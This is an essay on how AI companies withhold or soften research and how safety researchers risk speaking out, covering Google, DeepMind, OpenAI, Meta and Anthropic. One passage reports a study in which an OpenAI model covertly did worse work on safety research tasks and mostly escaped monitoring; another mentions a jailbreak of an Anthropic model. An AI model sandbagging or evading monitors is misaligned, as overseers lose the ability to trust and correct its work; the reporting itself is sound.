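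A draft seen by Reuters included concerns that such systems can promote disinformation, produce discriminatory results, narrow the range of content people see and contribute to political polarisation, according to a passage of the Reuters story reproduced in Hasnain's link blog post *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*. The final publication replaced these concerns with more favourable language.

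This is the clearest case described here of researchers at an AI company softening a finding, because there is a draft, a request and a changed text. But it is closer to ordered suppression than to self-censorship, since a manager told the authors what to do. They may also have agreed that the draft was one-sided. If they censored themselves in their next paper, they would write the positive version first, and there would be no earlier draft to compare it with.

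### Timnit Gebru's paper

A few months later, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over another paper. She was known for helping to show that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. The paper, which she wrote with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others, was about the risks of large language models, which are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text. Google already used one in its search engine.

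The draft, which Bender gave to reporters for MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), made four main criticisms of large language models. Training them takes a great deal of energy and money. Their training datasets are too large for anyone to check properly for racist or abusive text. Work on ever larger models draws effort away from models that might understand language or learn from less data. The draft also warned that fluent machine-written text makes it easier to fool people.

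On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that Google had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had given reviewers only a day before submitting it to a conference. By his account, Gebru had said she would resign unless the company met certain conditions, and it was unwilling to do so. Gebru said she had only asked to negotiate a leaving date when she returned from holiday, and that Google cut off her email before then.

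An employer can reasonably want more than a day to read a paper that carries its name. The complaint about missing research is harder to assess. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some work on efficiency and bias, though it argued that this work hadn't gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If Google applied that standard mainly to papers criticising its products, it was filtering out criticism, even if the standard itself was sensible. One colleague's experience isn't enough to establish that Google applied it this way.

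Like the FAA's specialists, Gebru didn't censor herself. The evidence of fear comes from her co-authors. Bender, who had tenure, discussed the paper openly with reporters but asked not to name co-authors at Google, for fear of repercussions. They had all put their names to the same analysis and differed mainly in who employed them. Bender worried about a "chilling effect" on AI ethics research, much of which takes place inside large technology companies because they have the money. Still, more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest at the time.

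Some researchers also hold a university post and can publish under that affiliation if their employer consents. Gebru said that Google staff laughed when she asked to list a different affiliation, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. The article mainly covers a later, milder case involving a peer-reviewed paper co-written by Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper argued that a superintelligent AI could end up in a contest with humanity that would be fatal for the loser. DeepMind didn't stop the paper, but said that the authors had listed the company's name in error and that Hutter had done the work solely for his university. It declined to say whether it agreed with the conclusions.

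### DeepMind's six-month embargo

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Two years later the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made publishing much harder. The newspaper interviewed seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the report as saying that researchers now needed several people's approval to publish and that the company could hold certain papers for six months. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI.

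The scientists described several kinds of paper that DeepMind was reluctant to publish, each for a different reason. Some would have given rivals a useful technique. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper today. That paper introduced the 2017 Google design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. Other papers made Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, look worse than the models of a competitor, which Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* identifies as OpenAI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind also blocked some work on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems because it didn't want to appear hostile.

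The first group mostly involves trade secrets. The comparisons that Gemini lost are much closer to the levee case, since customers might punish Google for an accurate result. The blocked work on rivals' weaknesses is odd because publishing it might have helped Google in the short run. A company that expects retaliation may keep quiet about a competitor's flaws so that the competitor won't publicize the company's own flaws, and then the public doesn't hear about either.

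DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, but said that it remained committed to research and still published hundreds of papers a year. Fortune (2025) reported that in the same week DeepMind released a 145-page paper on the safety of future AI systems, co-written by its co-founder Shane Legg, that discussed possible human extinction. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) described nearly two years of work by the company's main team on existential risk from AI. DeepMind researchers evidently can publish on extinction. It may even be an easier subject than a test that Gemini fails, because a bad score for Gemini hurts only Google, while a warning about advanced AI applies to every developer.

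Carlini (2025), who finds security flaws in AI systems, had published a signed account, *Career Update*, a month before the newspaper's report. In it, he explained why he was leaving for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after seven years at Google Brain and DeepMind. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and blamed the laboratory's leaders, not his immediate managers. To outsiders he seemed to be publishing normally, but he said he had managed it only by being willing to "just force my way through", regardless of the rules.

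In the model of dissent by Daymude and colleagues, Carlini would have high boldness. He said he knew he could easily find another job. A colleague who had the same results but also a mortgage and a work visa might have given up at the second round of approvals. Anyone judging DeepMind's openness by its published security papers would mainly be counting work by people like Carlini.

Carlini also wanted papers written without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief", which suggests that somebody at DeepMind had asked for it. He chose not to describe specific disputes in public, so his post doesn't show that he or anyone else watered down a result. Other former employees may have had less choice about what to say. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, some DeepMind contracts in Britain barred criticism of the company for life,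 though Google told staff in October 2026 that it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave.

AI companies can publish less research without blocking any papers. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind had reorganised itself around improving and selling Gemini, at the expense of open-ended science. A researcher who moves to a product team publishes less even if nobody objects to anything she writes. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* points out that AI companies in general, not only Google, now keep private some research that they might once have shared.

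### OpenAI and problems without solutions

Tom Cunningham, a data scientist on the OpenAI team that studies how AI affects the economy, left in September 2025. In December, WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible economic harms, such as job losses, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

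Accounts of Cunningham's parting message differ slightly. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he wrote that the team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm. The WIRED extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* gives a milder version, in which he describes a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy. That version is probably safer to rely on because it is closer to WIRED's own words, but it still comes from people who had seen the message, and Cunningham declined to comment.

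The team's place in the company gave it a reason for caution. Its head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs and became known for handling political crises. Not long before WIRED's story, the team had announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That estimate may well be right, but a reader can't tell how much weight to give it without knowing whether the team could have published an equally solid estimate of the jobs lost.

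After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. Months earlier, a former OpenAI policy researcher had described a similar expectation in *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in a research training programme. The former employee said that publishing on policy had become much harder for anyone who had "a problem without also publishing a solution".

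A rule of publishing only problems that have solutions withholds the findings outsiders most need, though it seems reasonable for a company to ask its researchers for solutions. Suppose a team discovers twenty serious problems in a year and solves twelve. If the company publishes only those twelve, legislators read nothing about the other eight, which might call for a law. The rule is especially hard on economists who find that AI is destroying jobs, because any remedy probably lies with governments.

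Other OpenAI researchers have had different experiences. The same post quotes Leo Gao, who works there, as saying that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met such pushback on several projects. Calvin French-Owen, another former employee, thought most of OpenAI's safety work went unpublished, but he was mainly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech and self-harm. When Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, left in 2024, he complained that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about.

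These accounts may all be accurate, because approval could be easy for a technical paper on how models behave and hard for a policy paper on what governments should do about it.

### Studies that nobody starts

More people notice when a company blocks a finished paper than when a study never begins, because the paper's authors know what the company stopped and may leak it.

In 2025 four current and former Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents and alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), the employees said that Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm. They also said that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual reality, to avoid regulatory concerns. Leaked documents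 show that Meta staff had worried since at least 2017 about children lying about their age to use the company's virtual-reality headsets.

Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. This is a serious concern, because American law restricts collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. But if the employees reported the advice correctly, privacy explains the deletions better than it explains the advice, because a company could seek parents' consent or ask an outside body to do the study.

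Lawyers also have reason to prefer that a company not study its product's dangers, because if it finds one and continues to sell the product, a court may later treat the finding as proof that it knew. Meta had already learned from an earlier leak that internal research could damage the company. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had released documents that included research on Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health. Regulators and litigants who punish a company for what it knew may therefore discourage it from doing such research.

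The advice at Meta was more like an instruction than self-censorship. But researchers can reach the same decision without talking to a lawyer. A hypothetical researcher, for example, has time for one study in the next six months. She could test whether her company's chatbot gives worse medical advice than a rival's. Publishing that study would be worth 10 to her, but she expects only a 25% chance of approval. Or she could develop a faster way of running tests, which would be worth 4 to publish and which she thinks has a 90% chance of approval. If an unpublished study is worth nothing to her, the medical study has an expected value of 2.5 and the testing method 3.6, so she chooses the testing method.

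A high approval rate is poor evidence that a company's review is tolerant. If forty researchers face the same choice and reason in the same way, the reviewers will never see a study of medical advice. They will approve 36 of the 40 papers they receive, and the company can truthfully say that it allows nine papers in ten. Suppose the company then becomes more open and approves half of the medical studies. Such a study is now worth 5 to each researcher, so all forty do one. The company publishes twenty unflattering papers instead of none, but its approval rate drops from 90% to 50%.

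Whether a study can be published matters a good deal in deciding whether to do it. One DeepMind scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", since researchers depend on papers to get their next job. An embargo also makes a study less attractive, even if approval is certain, because six months later a rival may have published the same idea or the model it tested may no longer be in use. A study can still be worth doing if the company uses it to fix the product, as surely happens with some unpublished safety work, though outsiders then benefit from the fix without learning about the fault.

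According to the blogger Berkowitz, DeepMind defended the changes to its rules by saying that they showed researchers early on what they could publish and so prevented wasted effort. Google's 2020 policy, which had researchers consult lawyers before pursuing a sensitive topic, had the same advantage. Both save effort by getting researchers to drop work before they do it. This helps a researcher whose paper would disclose a trade secret. But when the dropped work might have produced an unwelcome finding about safety, nobody will know what it would have shown.

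The published accounts of DeepMind's rules describe papers that the company delayed or blocked, but none mentions a specific study that a researcher decided not to begin. Some studies that never begin wouldn't count as self-censorship. For example, a newcomer may learn in the first month which subjects are unlikely to be published and never become curious about them.

### When a government punishes the company

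The US government is an outside actor in the full sense, and in 2026 it penalised an AI company twice. Both cases involved Anthropic.

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, in effect blacklisting it on national security grounds. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that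 month. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The Pentagon was responding to a dispute over how the military could use a product, not to a technical finding, so the case is not evidence that Anthropic or anyone else withheld research. But other companies can see from it how large a penalty the government is willing to impose on a company that displeases it. The two rulings do little to reassure a cautious reviewer, because after one court called the government's action illegal retaliation, another let the government achieve much the same thing under a different law.

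The government's other action had more to do with technical analysis. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, some of whose employees were foreign nationals, switched the models off for everybody. According to Sherwood News, the company said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safety restrictions. It played down the problem and said the same technique could affect other companies' models. The Wall Street Journal traced the decision to conversations between officials and Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, whose researchers had got past some of Fable 5's restrictions. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis.

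There may have been a good security case for the order, though officials explained it only briefly. Before the order, a report that somebody could bypass a model's safeguards meant bad publicity and a few weeks of repairs for an AI company. Now the company may also lose the product worldwide for more than two weeks. Paper reviewers who remember June 2026 therefore have a reason to hold such reports back, and researchers who expect this have a reason not to write them. Nobody has shown that this has happened. The same fear could also lead companies to look harder for jailbreaks before release, which would improve safety even if they published less about them.

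### Good reasons to keep a paper inside

AI companies often have good reasons to withhold research. A company that spends heavily on a better training method has no duty to give it to competitors. Working instructions for a jailbreak would help people misuse a model that is already on sale. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so publishing them could speed up the development that worries safety researchers. A preliminary result may cause a false alarm and make people take the next warning less seriously.

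*On closed-door AI safety research* adds the stranger argument that papers describing how AI systems deceive people might teach future models to do so, because models learn from public text. It also gives the most mundane explanation, which is that writing a good paper takes weeks and the team has moved on. Its author is confident that the leading companies keep some safety research to themselves, but is much less sure why, and thinks harmless reasons probably account for most of it. This is a sensible reading, since the evidence is largely conversations with a few current and former employees.

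Quality control also helps readers, and Dean said that he wanted Google's review to be as rigorous as a journal's. But the company decides how rigorous to be with each paper, and usually doesn't publish its reasons. Its review can be biased even if nobody lies, because most literature reviews have gaps, and a reviewer who dislikes a paper's conclusion will find more of them.

Secrecy about a jailbreak is legitimate when a researcher reports it privately to the developer. The same may be true of a warning that one company passes to another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This reasoning doesn't apply to a comparison in which Gemini does worse than its rival, because the comparison contains nothing dangerous and the customers who could act on it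 don't get to see it.

Safety methods are the hardest to classify. The post cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people in the self-driving car industry and found that companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. If an AI company finds a better way to stop its models from deceiving users, it has a normal commercial reason to keep the method secret, which leaves everyone else's models less safe. Anthropic says it doesn't work this way. One of its researchers told the post's author in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. Carlini got the same impression from more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff. He was about to join the company when he wrote this, and acknowledged he had received special treatment.

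### What unflattering papers can reveal

Companies sometimes publish results that embarrass them. In November 2026 OpenAI released *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model covertly did worse work on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when researchers described the work as improving AI capabilities, and about 10% when they described it as safety research. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and the company couldn't find the exact cause.

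The paper is evidence that OpenAI sometimes publishes problems it has not solved. OpenAI released it even though the company could not fully explain the finding, which concerned one of its own models and gave critics an obvious line of attack.

But readers can't tell from the paper how many others OpenAI held back. Suppose one company makes five embarrassing discoveries in a year and publishes them all, while another makes fifty and publishes five. The two would look equally candid to an outsider who didn't know how many discoveries each had made, and only the companies have those figures. The second company may also have published the five that employees were likely to leak or that outside testers would soon have found.

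Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a paper by Facebook employees, which showed that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts at once. Facebook had struggled with hate speech since its early days and had presumably tried other measures, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed or made things worse. They thought it more likely that earlier attempts had failed and gone unpublished than that the company's first attempt had succeeded.

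They also found that studies of Meta's platforms used different statistical standards for good and bad news. One internal study of benefits to well-being counted results with a p-value below 0.10 as significant. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, which Meta carried out with outside collaborators, were stricter. In one, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant. The correction was good practice, because a study that tests many outcomes will usually find a few apparent effects by chance. But the corrected result would still have counted as significant under the standard used for benefits.

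A company can also be open about one subject and guarded about another. Suppose it would publish 80% of its bad findings about how its models behave in tests, but only 10% of its bad findings about jobs. Suppose also that each area has a 30% chance of a serious problem before anyone looks, and that the company's researchers are certain to find any such problem. By the formula for silence used for the levees, hearing nothing lowers the chance of a problem to 8% for test behaviour, but only to 28% for jobs. A reader who took the paper on covert underperformance as a sign that OpenAI is candid about everything would put both figures at 8%.

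## What AI safety researchers risk by speaking

A researcher who can't get a paper past her company's reviewers can still resign and say what she knows, or say it without resigning and risk being fired. Once she leaves, the company becomes a powerful outside actor. It can sue her, cut off her access to its models, or make life harder for friends who still work there. Until 2024, OpenAI could also threaten to take back money that departing employees had already earned.

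### OpenAI's exit agreements

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post co-written by Adam Scholl, quotes the terms. Signers agreed not to make disparaging statements to anyone, accepted liability for all damages if they broke the agreement, and promised to keep its terms secret for ever. OpenAI threatened employees who refused to sign that it would cancel their vested equity (shares already earned) or stop them from selling it. This threat apparently began in 2019, since earlier employees had worked for a pure non-profit and owned no shares. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual".

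The secrecy clause silenced staff and also misled outsiders. Anyone who noticed how few former employees criticised OpenAI could easily have taken that as a good sign, because they would have assumed far too high a reporting rate in the formula for silence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign its exit agreement when he left in April 2024. He wanted to keep the right to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps insiders at AI companies raise concerns. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the exit agreements in Vox,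 and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provisions, though a signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a court in 2025 that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. OpenAI did not comment directly on that allegation.

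OpenAI told former staff in a memo that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it, unless the clause was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his shares, according to the biographical article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

Some people stayed quiet even after OpenAI released them from the ban on criticism. One former employee wrote in a comment on the *Canaries* post that OpenAI's email had lifted the ban but not the duty to keep the agreement secret. This person therefore hesitated to tell anyone about the release, but asked OpenAI for permission and got it. The post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed the agreement, of whom only five had publicly reported being free, though many of the others may have had nothing to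 say.

Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements, but it began removing them in June 2024 and said it wouldn't enforce the old ones. AIWI reports that a January 2026 index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that such agreements can't block whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google got 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got 0. The scores measure companies' public statements, which can differ from their contracts. Google got its 7 several months before it told staff it wouldn't enforce the lifetime ban on criticism in some of DeepMind's British contracts.

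### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the public depends on employees to speak because AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share what they know. Ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal.

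They asked companies to commit to four things:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

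The last request went furthest, but the signers accepted that employees should first use an anonymous channel if their company had a working one.

The signatures are evidence of fear. Six of the eight former employees signed by name, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of DeepMind. The other four, all from OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Thirteen people are too few for a reliable comparison, but they all agreed with the same text, so differences of opinion can't explain who signed by name.

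OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. Nanda still leads a research team at DeepMind, according to AIWI.

### Costs that remain without the clause

Non-disparagement agreements may have done less to keep people quiet than the attention they received suggests. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote under the *Canaries* post that the financial threat had never affected any decision. The commenter thought stronger pressures came from confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

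Confidentiality agreements are the main restriction on technical analysis, because a safety researcher's findings nearly always come from internal tests. A ban on disparagement adds a further restriction only when the criticism rests on public information, since confidentiality already covers whatever an employee saw at work. Kokotajlo gave up a great deal to avoid the exit agreement, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

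Equity can discourage criticism without any threat from the company, because employees who leave lose their unvested shares. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training AI models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported what he had given up. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still owned shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, which he was also criticising.

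Former employees who hold vested shares have a financial stake in the company's reputation. Markov was one of twelve former OpenAI employees who asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. This kind of risk is a weak deterrent to most warnings. If a critic owns $2 million in shares and his blog post lowers their value by 0.1%, he loses $2,000. He could lose much more by supporting a lawsuit that threatens the whole company.

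Researchers who leave also lose early access to new models and the computing power to study them. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, the company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he was undecided because accepting might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. The company could later withdraw such help from an independent researcher who accepts it.

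References are harder to assess because managers seldom give bad ones in writing. The METR commenter worried that a company might become less keen to collaborate, and that harsher penalties might fall on colleagues who stayed behind. But the signers of the 2024 letter don't seem to have been blacklisted. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic, and Kokotajlo runs his own research group. A rival may even welcome someone who has criticised OpenAI, but Coxon criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves him fewer places to work.

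Employees who speak can lose influence even if they keep their jobs. Meyer recalls that Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Staff could see that even a director's research might cause trouble. In a more recent and disputed case, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed allowing pornographic content on ChatGPT. CNN reported in February 2026 that the company had accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", and said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Colleagues unsure which account to believe may still have become more careful.

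### AIWI's case collection

AIWI has published 22 cases of insiders who spoke out, chosen from more than 70 it found at AI and technology companies. Six of the insiders are named, including Kokotajlo and Timnit Gebru. The consequences for the other four varied widely.

- Frances Haugen released Facebook's internal research, and her testimony helped to shape online safety laws in the European Union and Britain.
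- Jack Poulson spent about a month asking Google about a censored search engine that it was secretly building for China. He then resigned and campaigned against it, and Google dropped the project.
- Shane Jones warned regulators that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures. Microsoft updated some safety features and still employs him.
- Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and then faced surveillance and sanctions. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but AIWI lists him as still unemployed.

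Three of the six founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account. AIWI also found that every named case had some effect on the company, but this isn't a success rate, because warnings that achieved nothing, and the people who lost jobs over them, are unlikely to become well known. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side.

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* draws the sixteen anonymous cases, which date from March 2025 to February 2026, from press reports. Some, such as a story about stalled plans for data centres, have little to do with technical analysis. In one case that does concern it, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days.

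Anonymity may also protect people less than it used to. According to a single source quoted by The Information, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents, and gave it news articles to identify which employees had seen the leaked information. In the model by Daymude and colleagues, such a tool counts as increased surveillance, which can deter people from speaking before the company punishes anyone.

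### What people said when they left

Resignation statements are the most public evidence of what safety researchers think, but few describe a withheld finding. The table covers well-known departures other than Tom Cunningham's. It draws on Meyer, CNN, Nolan's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025), and El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026).

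| Person and company | Announced | Main reason or warning | About withheld or softened analysis? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | No |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Wanted fewer constraints, including on what he could publish | Yes |
| Richard Ngo, OpenAI | November 2024 | Found it hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world | No |
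| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI | November 2024 | Growing unease about changes inside the company | No |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | January 2025 | The race to build human-level AI is "a very risky gamble" | No |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril"; it is hard to let values govern actions | Unclear |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT could be used to manipulate people | No |
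| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI | March 2026 | A Pentagon deal needed more thought about surveillance and lethal weapons | No |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | "Neither company is acting responsibly" | Yes, in part |

Brundage thanked Altman for comments on a draft of his announcement, so he was hardly a bitter critic. He expected people to believe him more once he had left, because he thought warnings from industry sound like hype. Sharma gave no concrete examples, perhaps because of confidentiality or because he meant something more personal. Anthropic pointed out that he was not its head of safety.

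In August 2024, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was fit to publish. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) also reports his estimate that the number of OpenAI staff working on such risks had fallen from about 30 to 16. An OpenAI spokesperson repeated the company's earlier statement about its safety record and the value of debate.

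Coxon's statement gives the clearest description of people in the industry softening what they say in public. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. That would be self-censorship if they feared how investors, politicians or the public would react. But they might choose calmer words because they are unsure, or because they think calm people are more persuasive. Coxon also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with rivals, so he was warning about the industry's direction, not exposing a hidden result.

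### Who speaks and who doesn't

People who resign and explain why are a poor sample of safety researchers, because they are probably more worried than their colleagues, bolder, and better able to afford leaving their jobs.

Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and 40 of them have held back a finding out of fear. In a given year, 20% of those 40 leave, compared with 10% of the others, so the leavers are 8 who held something back and 6 who didn't. Half of the 8 then speak publicly. An outsider who counts public complaints finds 4 among 100 researchers and may conclude that the problem is rare. Another outsider persuades all 14 leavers to talk in confidence, learns that 8 had held something back, and concludes that 57% of all researchers have, although the true figure is 40%.

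Silence on departure is also weak evidence. El Observador notes that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, left without publicly blaming safety, although later reports linked Murati's departure to tensions over the pace of development. Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and testified to the US Senate that September. Markov left in June 2024 and made his court declaration ten months later.

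Some people speak publicly and stay at their companies. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that developers have no reliable way to align their systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI, and a company can hardly punish everyone when so many sign.

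These statements suggest that staff at Anthropic can discuss extinction fairly safely. But Hubinger and Marks are senior, and Anthropic's chief executive also warns about AI in public. A junior researcher with an unflattering test result can't assume she would get the same treatment.

### Staying quiet to keep influence

Many worried researchers stay at AI companies and keep their worries out of the press because they think they can do more good that way. If every cautious person resigned, the company would go on building AI with less cautious people. Someone who attacks the company in public may also no longer be invited to the meetings where it makes decisions. When Brundage left OpenAI, he still thought people should work there, provided they took seriously how their actions and statements would shape its culture. Morris's honest adviser reasons similarly when she calls an unsafe levee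 safe to protect her influence over the next one.

A researcher can do more good by withholding a finding to keep her influence. Suppose publishing it would do 10 units of good but end her influence at the company. If she withholds it, she will have a say in ten more decisions, each with a 10% chance that she gets a safer choice worth 20 units. The expected value of withholding it is then 10 × 0.1 × 20 = 20 units, twice that of publishing.

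But that depends on her using the influence. If she also keeps quiet in meetings to avoid annoying anyone, she has almost no chance of changing a decision and has given up the 10 units for nothing. Leike seems to have avoided this mistake. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time" before he reached a breaking point.

The researcher can also repeat this argument indefinitely. A year later she has another finding worth 10 and another ten decisions ahead of her, so staying looks better again. She will reach the same answer each time until she finds something worth more than 20. This is fine if she really has a 10% chance each time. If the true chance is 2%, staying is worth only 4, and she should have published at the start.

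She would be slow to find out whether her chance of winning each argument was 10% or 2%. At 10%, she would still lose five in a row 59% of the time. At 2%, she would lose all five 90% of the time, so five defeats would be weak evidence either way. Twenty straight defeats would be much better evidence, because the figures are then 12% and 67%, but by that time the company may have released several new models.

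A researcher's opinions may also change while she waits to speak. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority view and people's incentives shape what counts as reasonable inside a company, so it was no surprise that each company decided it would be good for humanity if it won the race. If a researcher comes to share her company's view, self-censorship has become capture. Kokotajlo regretted not leaving sooner, but this is only one side of the evidence, since confidentiality can prevent people who stayed and won an argument from describing it.

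Coxon thought Anthropic as a whole had made a similar bet. By his account, its staff understand the danger but are racing to build powerful AI first because they expect rivals to be less responsible. That reasoning gives the company a new excuse at every step to continue.

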